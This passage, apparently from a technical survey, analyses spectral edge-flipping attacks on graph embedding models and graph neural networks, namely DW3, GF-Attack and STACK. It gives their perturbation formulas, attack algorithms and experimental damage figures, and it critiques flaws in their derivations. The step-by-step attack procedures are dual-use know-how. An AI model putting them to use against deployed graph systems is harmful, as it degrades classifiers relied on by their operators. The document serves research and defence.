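The 0.01 is missing because the flip changes the degrees, so $u^\top D'u$ becomes $1+\Delta w(u_i^2+u_j^2)$, which is 0.9 here, instead of 1. Dividing the estimated change by 0.9 gives exactly 0.1, the correct change. On the path, the same division moves the estimate for the eigenvalue 0.5 from −0.5 to −0.1, which is closer but still wrong because the pattern also changes.

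This correction is largest at nodes with few neighbours. The scaling $\sum_i d_iu_i^2=1$ means that $u_i^2$ can't exceed $1/d_i$, so flipping a single edge can't change any eigenvalue much through the degree of a node with 100 neighbours, but it can change one a lot through the degree of a node with one neighbour.

### Close and repeated eigenvalues

A flip also mixes patterns together. For the eigenvalue $\lambda_y$, the first term that the formula leaves out is

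$$\sum_{z:\,\lambda_z\ne\lambda_y}\frac{\big(u_z^\top(\Delta A-\lambda_y\Delta D)u_y\big)^2}{\lambda_y-\lambda_z}\;-\;\Delta\lambda_y\,\Delta w\,(u_{yi}^2+u_{yj}^2).$$

The second part is the degree correction from the complete graph. The sum measures mixing and grows as eigenvalues get closer together. *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)* (Bamieh, 2020) derives the corresponding series for ordinary eigenvalues, with the same gaps in the denominators. If two eigenvalues are 0.001 apart, even a slight coupling between their eigenvectors can invalidate the estimate.

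Repeated eigenvalues cause a further problem because their eigenvectors aren't unique. In the complete graph of 11 nodes, −0.1 occurs ten times, and any pattern whose values sum to zero is an eigenvector. One suitable choice of eigenvectors includes $e_i-e_j$ and a second pattern with 1 at both $i$ and $j$ and $-\tfrac29$ at the other nine nodes. When the edge $(i,j)$ is removed, the formula predicts −0.01 and −0.19 for these two, close to the true values of 0 and −0.2. But half-and-half mixtures of the two patterns are equally valid eigenvectors of the clean graph, and for them the formula predicts no change.

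Bamieh shows that the series holds only for a basis adapted to the change. An attacker who decomposes the clean graph once uses the same basis for every flip, and it can't suit them all. Sparse networks can contain many repeated eigenvalues, although Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, consider them rare in practice. For example, if two nodes have the same third node as their only neighbour, the vector with 1 on one, −1 on the other and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Each further node attached only to that neighbour adds another copy of the eigenvalue.

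### Why the estimate works better on Cora

The method may still work on a graph of thousands of nodes. Because of how the eigenvectors are scaled, the squares of a node's entries, summed over all eigenvectors, equal $1/d_i$. For an end node of the path, this total is 1, an average of 0.25 over four eigenvectors. A one-neighbour node on Cora has the same total spread over 2,810 eigenvectors, an average of about 0.0004. Most eigenvalues therefore move very little when one edge changes, and the neglected products are smaller still. The exceptions are eigenvalues whose eigenvectors are concentrated on a few nodes.

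Bojchevski and Günnemann compared estimated and exact eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips on Cora. The average error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues, and the same was true of the sums of powers that enter DW3. This is reassuring, but an attacker ranks flips by the changes they cause, which are also tiny, so the error needs to be small relative to those changes.

Their check of the whole loss is more informative, because DW3's correlation of 0.90 with the true loss reflects the combined errors from the estimated eigenvalues, the singular-value bound and the missing logarithm.

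### The attack

The general attack, which aims to damage the embeddings of the whole network, has four steps:

1. Compute the generalised eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph.
2. List the candidates. For additions, sample 20,000 pairs of unconnected nodes. For removals, take every edge except those set aside to prevent isolated nodes.
3. For each candidate, estimate all the new eigenvalues, convert them into the bounds on the singular values, sort these and compute DW3.
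4. Flip the $f$ candidates with the highest scores.

Bojchevski and Günnemann give the running time for $C$ candidates as $O(|V|\cdot|E|+C\,|V|\log|V|)$. The first term is for the decomposition, and the second is for sorting about $|V|$ values per candidate. Computing the eigenvalue changes took a few seconds on their datasets, and the work is easy to parallelize because each candidate's score is independent of the others.

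The memory savings are smaller than the formula suggests, because the spectral tail contains almost all the eigenvalues. Scoring a flip therefore requires almost all the eigenvectors, which together hold about $|V|^2$ numbers, or nearly 8 million for Cora and 389 million for PubMed.

Sampling also restricts the search, since the 20,000 candidates cover about 0.5% of the possible edge additions on Cora. On average, the best candidate in such a sample ranks only about 197th among all additions. Bojchevski and Günnemann report that sampling works well in practice, and they average their results over five trials.

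The attack also scores each flip as if it were the only one, then makes hundreds together, even though flips interact. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried periodically recomputing the exact eigenvalues during the attack and saw no benefit. For additions, a different variant did better. It first adds several times $f$ random edges, then uses the loss to choose which of them to remove until only $f$ remain.

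### The gradient alternative, DW2

DW2 applies the same perturbation idea at a later stage of the calculation. It starts from the eigenvectors $u_p$ of $\hat M$, the matrix with the logarithm that DeepWalk approximately factorises, and keeps them fixed while the matrix changes:

$$\mathcal L_{DW2}(A')=\Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{|V|}\big(u_p^\top(\hat M+\Delta\hat M)u_p\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

The error is at most $\|\Delta\hat M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the entries of $\hat M$. An attacker can differentiate DW2 with respect to the adjacency matrix without differentiating an eigenvalue decomposition, and then flip the edges with the most promising gradients.

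DW2's correlation with the true loss is low (0.11), probably because one flip changes every walk that passes through that edge, so $\Delta\hat M$ can have many large entries and the error bound is then weak. Clipping also causes a problem for gradients. Two distant nodes on Cora have an entry of 0 in $\hat M$, and an infinitesimal edge between them leaves it at 0 because clipping maps any ratio below 1 to 0, so the gradient for that entry is zero. But if a whole edge is added and each node then has five neighbours, the direct link alone raises the ratio to about 25 and the entry to about 3.2 under the experimental settings $T=b=5$.

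### Damage to DeepWalk

After choosing the flips, Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk on the altered graph and trained a logistic regression classifier on the new embeddings. The largest effect was on PolBlogs, where adding only about 1,000 links reduced classification performance by more than 23%. The same graph was more robust to link removals.

Removing edges did lower DeepWalk's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the two citation graphs. The table gives the percentage change for DeepWalk computed by factorisation and by its original skip-gram training. The baseline removes edges according to their eigenvector centrality, which is high for edges that touch other well-connected edges.

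| Graph | Edges removed | DW3, factorisation | DW3, skip-gram | Centrality rule, factorisation | Centrality rule, skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 250 (3.1%) | −3.59 | −3.97 | −0.61 | −0.65 |
| Cora | 500 (6.3%) | −5.22 | −4.71 | −0.71 | −1.22 |
| Citeseer | 250 (6.8%) | −7.59 | −5.73 | −0.40 | −1.16 |
| Citeseer | 500 (13.6%) | −9.68 | −11.47 | −2.15 | −2.33 |

The attack did several times as much damage as the centrality rule in every row. The losses are still moderate for budgets this large. Removing one in seven Citeseer edges lowered the score by about a tenth.

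A real attacker rarely controls every account or page in a network. To simulate this, Bojchevski and Günnemann excluded any flip that touched a randomly chosen 10%, 25% or 50% of Cora's nodes. Protecting 50% of the nodes rules out about three quarters of all node pairs. The attack did less damage as more nodes were protected, but it still harmed the embeddings and still beat the simple rules.

Degree and centrality are not enough for a defender to spot the chosen edges, or for an attacker to find them without computing eigenvalues. Bojchevski and Günnemann examined the 1,000 highest-ranked edges on Cora. The endpoints included nodes of low, medium and high degree, and the edges' centrality scores had much the same distribution as those of the remaining edges. This doesn't rule out other patterns, such as a tendency to choose edges inside or between communities.

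### Attacking one node or one set of links

To make a classifier wrong about a particular node, the attacker needs to know where that node's embedding will move, and this depends on the eigenvectors. Going back to the first-order equation and solving for $\Delta u$ gives

$$\Delta u=-(A-\lambda D)^+\big(\Delta A-\Delta\lambda D-\lambda\Delta D\big)u.$$

The matrix $A-\lambda D$ has no ordinary inverse because it sends $u$ to zero, so the formula uses the pseudo-inverse, written with a plus sign. The pseudo-inverse depends only on the clean graph, so the attacker can compute it once per eigenvector and reuse it for every flip. The whole computation took Bojchevski and Günnemann a few minutes on their datasets.

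Small gaps are a more serious problem here than for eigenvalues. Apart from a multiple of $u_y$ itself, the change in the eigenvector is a mixture of the other patterns $u_z$, each with the weight

$$\frac{u_z^\top(\Delta A-\lambda_y\Delta D)u_y}{\lambda_y-\lambda_z}.$$

The gap now divides the first-order term, the very thing the attacker wants to estimate, and not just a neglected correction.

The A_class attack targets a node $t$. The attacker first trains a classifier on clean embeddings built from $U\sum_r\Lambda^r$. The candidates are all flips that touch $t$, since initial experiments showed that flips elsewhere did far less damage. For each candidate, the attacker estimates the new embedding of $t$ and computes the margin, which is the predicted probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. The attacker then chooses the flips with the lowest margins,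 averaged over ten classifiers. Unlike the general attack, A_class needs a trained classifier and labels, including the correct label of $t$.

Bojchevski and Günnemann targeted every node of Cora and then retrained standard DeepWalk embeddings. With $d_t+3$ flips for a target with $d_t$ neighbours, the attack left 77.89% of targets misclassified on average, compared with 33.64% for random flips. High-degree nodes were harder to attack. The simple rules never succeeded against them, but A_class sometimes did. The budget is generous, since a paper with two links could gain five more, or lose both and gain three false ones. This partly explains why random flips succeeded against a third of the targets.

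Attacks on link prediction use a different score. The attacker picks a set of node pairs and tries to make real links among them look unlikely and absent links look likely, without changing those pairs directly. Each candidate flip is scored by the average precision that the estimated embeddings would achieve on the set, and the attacker prefers lower scores. On Cora, where the target set contained a tenth of the edges and three times as many non-edges, flipping around 12.5% of edges reduced performance by almost 10%. Removing edges was more effective than adding them.

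*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018), which appeared at about the same time, takes a different approach to the same goal. It uses projected gradient descent to attack link prediction based on DeepWalk and a related method, LINE. It handles the inner training problem through the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that an optimal embedding must satisfy, so it does not need to estimate eigenvalues.

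### Spectral embeddings and a wrong sign

Spectral embedding uses the eigenvectors of the $K$ smallest Laplacian eigenvalues as node vectors, and its loss is the sum of those eigenvalues. An attacker can reuse almost everything. For a normalised Laplacian eigenvalue $\mu=1-\lambda$, the same algebra gives

$$\Delta\mu\approx\Delta w\big((u_i-u_j)^2-\mu(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big).$$

For the unnormalised Laplacian $L=D-A$, with unit-length eigenvectors, only the first part remains, so $\Delta\mu\approx\Delta w(u_i-u_j)^2$. Theorem 5 of Bojchevski and Günnemann has a minus sign in front of this expression, which would reverse the ranking of flips, but their proof leads to a plus. In the path, the second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue is 0.59, and the squared difference for the edge 1-4 is 1.71. Adding that edge turns the path into the ring, where the true value is 2. The plus sign gives an estimate of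 2.29, while the minus sign gives −1.12, which is impossible because Laplacian eigenvalues are never negative.

### Later uses of the technique

Jamadandi, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2024) use the normalised Laplacian formula constructively in *Spectral Graph Pruning Against Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*. They apply it to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, known as the spectral gap, and flip edges that increase it. A small gap indicates a bottleneck between parts of the graph. Unlike Bojchevski and Günnemann, they update the eigenvector after every flip. On a random graph of 30 nodes and 58 edges, their estimates usually came closer to the best achievable gap than those of *FoSR*.

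Deleting 20 edges chosen in this way raised the accuracy of a five-layer GCN from 70.3% to 77.5% on Roman-Empire, a dataset in which neighbours often belong to different classes. So an edge flip with a large effect on an eigenvalue can also help a model. Whether it helps or harms depends on which eigenvalue moves, in which direction, and how the labels are distributed across the graph.

Foth and colleagues use first-order estimates to attack graph transformers, models in which any node can draw information directly from any other. One of these, the Spectral Attention Network, receives entries of the Laplacian's eigenvectors as a kind of coordinate for each node. Ordinary gradients through an eigenvalue decomposition are unstable when eigenvalues are close, so the attack replaces the decomposition with the perturbation formulas and uses an adapted basis for repeated eigenvalues. The attacker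 knows the trained model and changes the graph after training, so this is evasion rather than poisoning.

On small synthetic graphs with six clusters, the network's accuracy was 76.1% without an attack and 65.7% after random flips of 1% of edges. Attacks using only gradients through the estimated eigenvectors lowered it to 57.1%. Attacks using only gradients through the attention mechanism lowered it to 53.9%, and using both gave 54.0%, so the eigenvector gradients were informative but added nothing to the attention gradients. On a dataset of Reddit discussion threads, the full attack on this network was less effective than reusing flips chosen against a GCN. Foth and colleagues suggest that this may be because the approximation adds noise or makes the optimisation harder.

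In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) found a case where the perturbation formula works and standard gradients fail. Their target, OpenGraph, is a pretrained model that converts any graph into a common format using the singular vectors of its normalised adjacency matrix. Projected gradient ascent had no effect beyond noise because no gradient passes through the singular vectors. With a budget of a tenth of the edges, flips chosen by first-order eigenvector perturbation reduced accuracy by 15% of its clean value, five times as much as random flips. Kumar and Mishra attribute OpenGraph's remaining resistance to nearly equal singular values, which leave the singular vectors poorly determined, rather than to real robustness.

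## GF-Attack: damaging the graph filter that models share

DW3 approximates DeepWalk's loss, which graph convolutional networks don't minimise, and it ignores the node features that they use. In *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019) chose to attack a component that both kinds of model share, the graph filter, which mixes the values of nearby nodes. GF-Attack picks edge flips that raise a score computed from the filter and the features. The extended version adds theorems about victim models of unknown depth. The attack lowers accuracy in experiments, but several steps of the argument for it fail, and most of these failures can be shown on the four-node path.

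### Node features as signals

In signal processing, a signal is a list of values over time. On a graph, a signal is one number per node, so a feature matrix $X$ with 1,000 columns contains 1,000 signals. A graph-shift matrix $S$ moves values along edges only, which means that $S_{ij}=0$ for any two different nodes without an edge. The normalised adjacency matrix, written $\hat A$, is one example and the Laplacian is another. A polynomial $h(S)$ combines several shifts, so it can reach nodes more than one edge away. Chang and colleagues describe a model as two operations:

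$$\tilde X=h(S)X,\qquad Z=\sigma(\tilde X\Theta).$$

The filter $h(S)$ comes from the graph, and Θ contains the trained weights. An attacker can damage $\tilde X$ without knowing Θ or any labels.

SGC has exactly this form, with $h(S)=S^K$ for $K$ layers. ChebyNet, an earlier graph network, adds up Chebyshev polynomials ($1$, $x$, $2x^2-1$ and so on) of a rescaled Laplacian. DeepWalk has no features, so its input signal is the identity matrix divided by $b$, the number of negative samples. Its filter is the average of the first $K$ powers of the random-walk matrix $P$, its weights are $\Theta=\mathrm{vol}(A)D^{-1}$, and σ is the elementwise logarithm. LINE, which learns from pairs of direct neighbours, is the case $K=1$. Chang and colleagues use $K$ for the number of layers or the window size and $T$ for the rank of an approximation, the reverse of their meanings in DW3.

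The table gives the factor by which each filter multiplies the patterns of the path 1-2-3-4. The filters use two layers, second-order polynomials or a window of two, except LINE, which always has a window of one.

| Eigenvalue λ of the pattern | SGC | GF-Attack's version of SGC, divided by 4 | ChebyNet with all coefficients 1 | DeepWalk | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
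| 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| −1/2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 | −0.13 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

All five models leave the constant pattern unchanged, but they differ in how they filter the most jagged one. SGC and DeepWalk suppress it, while LINE reverses its sign and keeps it at full strength. The models therefore apply different functions to the same eigenvalues, so an edge flip that disrupts one filter may not disrupt another.

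### Where the models don't quite fit

GF-Attack uses $\hat A+I$ as the shift matrix for SGC and GCN. It normalises the adjacency matrix before adding self-connections, whereas the real models add self-connections first. For a node with 100 neighbours, GF-Attack's filter gives the node's own features a weight of 1, and a real GCN layer gives them 1/101. On the path, the two filters have similar overall shapes but differ in which of the two jagged patterns they leave weaker.

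A two-layer GCN also applies a nonlinear function between its layers, so no single matrix $h(S)$ describes it. Chang et al. rely on the finding by Wu et al. that GCN and SGC filter features similarly. In their own experiments, SGC lost more accuracy than GCN in most settings, and they conjecture that the nonlinearity makes GCN more robust.

ChebyNet learns the coefficient of each polynomial, so an attacker who can't see its parameters doesn't know its filter. Chang and colleagues drop the coefficients. On the path, this produces a filter that triples the most jagged pattern, but a trained ChebyNet could do something quite different. The extended version limits its theory to models with fixed filters and attacks ChebyNet using the loss for GCN.

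Both versions also state that a $K$-layer SGC is equivalent to one ChebyNet layer, arguing that trained weights can absorb the difference between the two polynomials. The weights generally can't do this, because Θ multiplies from the right and so mixes features, while the polynomials mix nodes. The mistake is harmless because SGC already has the form that the attack requires.

DeepWalk fits the graph-filter form least well. The formula with the logarithm gives a large matrix, which DeepWalk approximately factorises to get the embedding. The "weights" $\mathrm{vol}(A)D^{-1}$ contain the degrees, which change with every edge flip, so an attacker cannot ignore them as constants. GF-Attack also leaves out the logarithm, as DW3 does.

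### From a low-rank residual to a score

To measure damage without labels, Chang and colleagues assume that good embeddings have low rank, which means that a few patterns account for nearly all of their content. They keep the $T$ largest eigenvalues of the altered graph's filter, discard the rest and measure how much of the filtered features disappears:

$$\mathcal L=\|h(S')X-h(S')_TX\|_F^2 .$$

Here $S'$ is the shift matrix of the altered graph, and $h(S')_T$ is the truncated filter. The attacker wants this residual to be large.

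If the filter is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length one. Write $h_i$ for its eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, and $c_i=\|v_i^\top X\|^2$ for the weight of pattern $i$ in the features. The discarded part is the sum of $h_iv_iv_i^\top X$ over all $i>T$. Because the $v_i$ are perpendicular, the cross terms vanish when one squares this sum, which leaves

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i>T}h_i^2c_i\ \le\ \Big(\sum_{i>T}h_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i>T}c_i\Big).$$

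GF-Attack maximises the right-hand side of the inequality, which is an upper bound on the squared residual. The 2019 paper omits the square, and without it the inequality can fail. With one discarded eigenvalue of 0.1 and a feature weight of 1, the unsquared residual is 0.1, which exceeds the supposed upper bound of 0.01. The extended version of the paper correctly squares the residual.

For a GCN or SGC with $K$ layers, the filter is $(\hat A+I)^K$, with eigenvalues $(\lambda+1)^K$. The score is therefore

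$$\sum_{i>T}(\lambda'_i+1)^{2K}\cdot\sum_{i>T}\|v_i^\top X\|^2,$$

where $\lambda'_i$ is the estimated $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the altered graph's normalised adjacency matrix. Since λ is never below −1, none of these filter eigenvalues is negative, so the smallest are also the smallest in absolute value and discarding them gives the best rank-$T$ approximation of the filter.

For DeepWalk with window $K$, the score is

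$$\sum_{i>T}\Big(\frac1{d_{\min}}\Big|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_i'^{\,k}\Big|\Big)^2\cdot\sum_{i>T}\|v_i^\top X\|^2 .$$

The first factor contains the familiar bound on singular values based on the smallest degree $d_{\min}$, which Chang and colleagues treat as an approximation. If $X$ is the identity divided by $b$, as their account of DeepWalk requires, every $c_i$ equals $1/b^2$ and the second factor is the same for every flip. The remaining factor is the square of DW3, apart from constants, the graph's volume and the choice of eigenvalues to discard.

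That last difference can matter a lot. DW3 sorts the sums of powers by absolute value, while GF-Attack's formula sorts the λ themselves. For LINE on the path with $T=2$, GF-Attack discards −½ and −1, whose squares sum to 1.25. The best rank-two approximation would keep 1 and −1 and discard ½ and −½, whose squares sum to 0.5. So for LINE, the "tail" in GF-Attack's score includes one of the two strongest patterns.

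### Choosing a flip for one target node

GF-Attack tries to make the victim misclassify a chosen node $t$. Given a budget of β flips, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. List every pair made up of $t$ and another node.
2. Decompose the clean normalised adjacency matrix once.
3. For each candidate, estimate the new eigenvalues with the same first-order formula that DW3 uses.
4. Compute the GCN or DeepWalk score, depending on the assumed type of victim.
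5. Make the β flips with the highest scores.

Restricting the candidates to pairs that include $t$ leaves only 2,809 on a graph the size of Cora-ML. In the 2019 experiments, GF-Attack took 12.78 seconds per target on Citeseer, compared with 146.58 for Bojchevski and Günnemann's single-node attack. The main experiments used $K=2$ and a budget of one flip per target. In those experiments, the extended version used the GCN score against every victim, including DeepWalk and LINE, so the attacker did not have to guess the victim's type.

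The target $t$ only determines which flips are candidates. The score measures the residual of the whole graph and has no term for $t$'s class, its neighbours' classes or the change in $t$'s filtered features. The attacker therefore picks the candidate flip that disturbs the whole spectrum most and hopes that this also makes $t$ harder to classify.

A GCN attack that discards the smallest eigenvalues should also strongly favour additions. At $\lambda=-1$, the first-order change from a flip between $i$ and $j$ is

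$$\Delta\lambda\approx\Delta w\,(u_i+u_j)^2,$$

so an addition ($\Delta w=1$) can only raise this eigenvalue, and with it the score, while a removal ($\Delta w=-1$) can only lower it. The preference weakens for eigenvalues further from −1.

Chang and colleagues also mistakenly state that the eigenvectors of $\hat A$ solve $Au=\lambda Du$. The eigenvalues are the same, but each entry of an eigenvector of $\hat A$ must be divided by the square root of the node's degree to give a solution $u$. Without this step, an attacker would predict that adding the edge 1-3 to the path changes the eigenvalue 1 to about 0.983, although that eigenvalue is 1 in every graph.

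### The bound can reverse the ranking

GF-Attack maximises an upper bound on the residual, so it matters whether a flip that raises the bound also raises the residual. According to a theorem in the extended version, the two are "monotonically related" if all the discarded eigenvalues have the same sign. The proof uses the fact that both quantities rise when any one eigenvalue grows in magnitude to argue that they must rank any two flips in the same order. That conclusion holds for one discarded eigenvalue but not for two.

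Suppose two discarded patterns have feature weights 4 and 1. One flip would leave them with filter eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0, and another would leave them with 0 and 0.9.

| Discarded filter eigenvalues | True residual | GF-Attack's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 | 0.64 × 5 = 3.20 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 | 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 |

No eigenvalue is negative, so the example meets the theorem's condition. The residual is three times as large for the first flip, yet the bound is larger for the second. GF-Attack multiplies two separate sums, so the bound doesn't reflect which eigenvalue goes with which feature weight.

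The bound also seems unnecessary. Chang and colleagues introduce it because the residual is "hard to optimize", but for perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, the residual equals $\sum h_i^2c_i$. Their derivation includes this sum as an intermediate upper bound before multiplying out the two factors. An attacker who keeps the clean eigenvectors can compute all the $c_i$ once, then evaluate each candidate with one weighted sum over the discarded eigenvalues, which takes about as much work as computing the bound.

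### Whether the features affect the choice

GF-Attack is supposed to improve on DW3 by using node features. In the 2019 formula, the feature factor contains the eigenvectors of the altered graph, so a flip could change it. But the algorithm in the same paper updates only the eigenvalues. The extended version's formula uses the clean graph's eigenvectors instead, which matches the algorithm but makes the feature factor constant if the same eigenvectors stay in the tail. Every candidate's score is then multiplied by the same number, so the attacker would choose the same flips even if all the features were random.

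Features could still matter if the attacker sorts the eigenvalues again after each flip, because different eigenvectors could then enter the tail. In GraphWar, a library that re-implements the attack, the scoring function uses one set of eigenvalues and eigenvectors for all candidate edges. Instead of the full feature matrix, it takes an argument called `x_mean`, which appears to hold one average per node. In a citation graph whose features mark which words occur in each paper, this average depends on how many of those words a paper contains, not which ones, so it holds little information about the paper's topic. Replacing the bound with the exact residual would make the features matter even with clean eigenvectors, since each eigenvalue would keep its own weight $c_i$.

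### Which end of the spectrum

In their papers, Chang and colleagues set $n-T=128$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and say that they use the smallest eigenvalues. This agrees with the derivation, in which the score covers everything outside the top $T$. The instructions for their released code describe a run with the 128 smallest eigenvalues, but then state that the published results used the "Top-128 and Top-Half largest". GraphWar also describes its setting as the largest eigenvalues. To reproduce the published results, it recommends using 128 for Citeseer and PubMed and half for Cora.

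"Largest" may be a slip, or it may refer to the Laplacian, whose largest eigenvalues correspond to the smallest adjacency eigenvalues. If the code selects the largest adjacency eigenvalues, the published results come from maximising the part of the filter that a low-rank approximation keeps. That attack would differ from the one in the derivation, and its success would be little evidence about the residual.

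The instructions also encourage users to tune the settings for better performance. An attacker without labels or predictions cannot tell whether a different $T$ does more damage, so a setting that varies by dataset is hard to choose.

### Attacking a model of unknown depth

The GCN score depends on $K$, and the attacker may not know how many layers the victim has. In the extended version, Chang and colleagues propose choosing a large $K$. If the tail contains only eigenvalues in $[-1, 0)$, then $\lambda+1$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising it to a higher power never makes it larger. For any given graph, the score for five layers is therefore no larger than the score for two, three or four, so an attacker who makes the five-layer score large ensures that the scores for those shallower victims are at least as large.

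The inequality holds under that condition, but the guarantee is weak. The score shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, and so does the lower bound it places on the other scores. A flip that maximises this bound also need not be a good flip for a shallow victim. Suppose one flip leaves a single nonzero value of $\lambda+1$ in the tail, 0.8, while another leaves three values of 0.6.

| Layers K in the score | One value of 0.8 | Three values of 0.6 | Preferred flip |
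|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.08 | three values of 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.389 | one value of 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.018 | one value of 0.8 |

The biggest value in the tail dominates the score when $K$ is large, but many moderate values can outweigh it when $K$ is small. The choice of $K$ therefore affects which edges the attacker flips, even if every score is a valid lower bound for the scores of shallower models. The argument also gives no guarantee for victims deeper than the attacker's $K$. If the tail includes positive eigenvalues, as it would if the code used the largest ones, their contributions grow with $K$ instead of shrinking.

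For DeepWalk, the corresponding theorem has a condition that no window size can meet. Let $f(K)$ be the sum of $\big(\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_i'^{\,k}\big)^2$ over the tail, and let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue other than −1. The theorem requires

$$K\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-T}{\min f}}\;\frac{1}{1+\lambda_{\min}},$$

where the minimum is over window sizes from 1 to $K$. But the proof also shows that $f(K)$ is less than $(n-T)/\big(K^2(1+\lambda_{\min})^2\big)$. The minimum can't exceed $f(K)$, so it too is below this limit, and rearranging gives $K$ strictly smaller than the right-hand side of the condition.

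The conclusion itself fails at ordinary window sizes. For an eigenvalue of −0.9 and a window of two, the powers −0.9 and 0.81 nearly cancel, and their average has absolute value 0.045. With a window of five, the average has absolute value 0.151. After squaring, the five-step contribution is about 11 times the two-step contribution, so the five-step contribution can't be a lower bound. Negative eigenvalues near −1 generally contribute much less for a small even window than for the next odd window.

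Chang and colleagues also tested the idea on Citeseer, against GCN and SGC with two to five layers and DeepWalk with windows of one to five. At every order they tried, the score produced edge flips that lowered accuracy, and the order-five score did the most damage in most cases. This is decent evidence that the attacker needn't match $K$ to the victim on that dataset. They consider the results consistent with their theorem, but a lower bound doesn't imply that the highest order should do best.

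### Fixed weights, retraining and low rank

Dropping Θ from the problem is valid only for evasion attacks. Chang and colleagues leave the analysis of poisoning to future work, but their main experiments are poisoning attacks. Evasion attacks don't apply to DeepWalk and LINE in this setting, because both methods must train on an altered graph to produce embeddings for it.

A single flip per target lowered GCN's accuracy on Cora by 4.76 percentage points with fixed weights and by 5.56 points after retraining. The theory doesn't explain why the drop was larger after retraining, since the score has no term for how the weights adapt.

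Even for evasion, fixing the weights doesn't lead to this score. With Θ constant, a flip changes the victim's output by changing $h(S)X\Theta$ to $h(S')X\Theta$. A natural measure of damage would compare the two, but GF-Attack's residual, like DeepWalk's loss, doesn't compare the perturbed graph with the clean one. A flip can therefore score highly by strengthening a tail pattern that the trained weights barely respond to.

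The link between the residual and the victim's performance depends on the claim that training implicitly minimises the residual. This is roughly true for DeepWalk, which is trained to find the best embedding with a limited number of dimensions. It can't be true for SGC, because the filtered features $h(S)X$ contain no trained weights, so training doesn't change their residual. GCN mixes the features with learned weights at every layer, but GF-Attack still computes the residual in its score from the graph and raw features alone.

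Low rank is also a poor definition of embedding quality. As the number of mixing steps in SGC grows, its filter approaches a rank-one matrix, and every node in a connected graph ends up with the same features up to a factor that depends on its degree. Such embeddings would have almost no residual but would be nearly useless for classification. *Cross-entropy loss and low-rank features have responsibility for adversarial examples*, by Nar and colleagues, is one of the works that Chang and colleagues cite for the low-rank property, and it ties low rank to vulnerability.

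The residual may capture very little of the filtered features. If nodes 1 and 2 of the path have a feature value of 1 and nodes 3 and 4 have a value of 0, then with $K=2$ and $T=2$ the residual makes up less than 0.01% of the squared size of the filtered features. Most of the signal lies in the two smooth patterns, which the score ignores.

Closing the path into a ring with the edge 1-4 raises the eigenvalue factor of the GCN score sixteenfold, from 0.0625 to 1, but lowers DW3 to 0. The scores move in opposite directions because the GCN filter includes self-connections, which let patterns with eigenvalue 0 pass through, while DeepWalk's filter removes them. The flip makes the two groups of nodes harder to tell apart, shrinking the smallest gap between their filtered values from 1.56 to 1, but a classifier can still separate them perfectly. GF-Attack would also miss the increase in the GCN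 score, because its first-order estimate swaps the two middle eigenvalues, so after sorting, the estimated eigenvalue factor is still 0.0625.

Chang and colleagues draw support from Entezari and colleagues, who found that Nettack, an attack that uses a surrogate model, mainly changes the components of the graph with small singular values, and that a low-rank approximation of the graph removes much of the attack's effect. Other defences use the same idea. For example, *SEA* (2025) describes Pro-GNN as learning a cleaned graph and a robust model together while constraining the graph to have low rank.

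This shows that one harmful attack leaves traces in a spectral tail, but it doesn't show that every flip that enlarges a tail is harmful. The tail is also different from GF-Attack's. The small singular values of an adjacency matrix come from eigenvalues near 0, whereas GF-Attack's filter adds 1 to every eigenvalue, so those near −1 end up closest to 0. On the path, a rank-two approximation of the normalised adjacency matrix keeps the most jagged pattern, but GF-Attack's filter removes it entirely. A defender who truncates the adjacency matrix may therefore preserve much of what GF-Attack alters.

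## Attacks that maximise the change in a graph's eigenvalues

DW3 and the score that Chang and colleagues use in GF-Attack are both computed from the altered graph alone, so an attacker maximising DW3 would not close the four-node path into a ring, even though this makes all four nodes look alike to DeepWalk. An attacker who measures the distance between the clean and altered graphs would detect this change, because two of the ring's eigenvalues differ from the path's by ½. STACK and SPAC take this approach.

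### STACK's generic filter

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, designed STACK for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model and can't query it. Since a flip that disrupts one model's filter may not disrupt another's, they start from a family of filters:

$$S=D^{-\alpha}AD^{-1+\alpha},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

$A$ has ones on its diagonal, so every node is its own neighbour, and the degrees in $D$ include these self-connections. Setting α = ½ gives exactly the matrix used in a GCN layer. Setting α = 1 gives the transition matrix of a random walk that sometimes stays where it is, which is similar but not identical to DeepWalk's walk.

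All members of the family have the same eigenvalues. If $Au=\lambda Du$, let $x=D^{1-\alpha}u$. Then

$$Sx=D^{-\alpha}AD^{-1+\alpha}D^{1-\alpha}u=D^{-\alpha}Au=\lambda D^{1-\alpha}u=\lambda x .$$

The choice of α affects the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues λ, so an attacker who uses only the eigenvalues doesn't need to guess α.

The attacker wants to change the filter as much as possible within the budget:

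$$\max_{A'}\ \|(S')^k-S^k\|_F ,$$

where $k$ is the number of mixing steps and the norm is the root of the summed squares of all entries. This objective still depends on α, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a lower bound:

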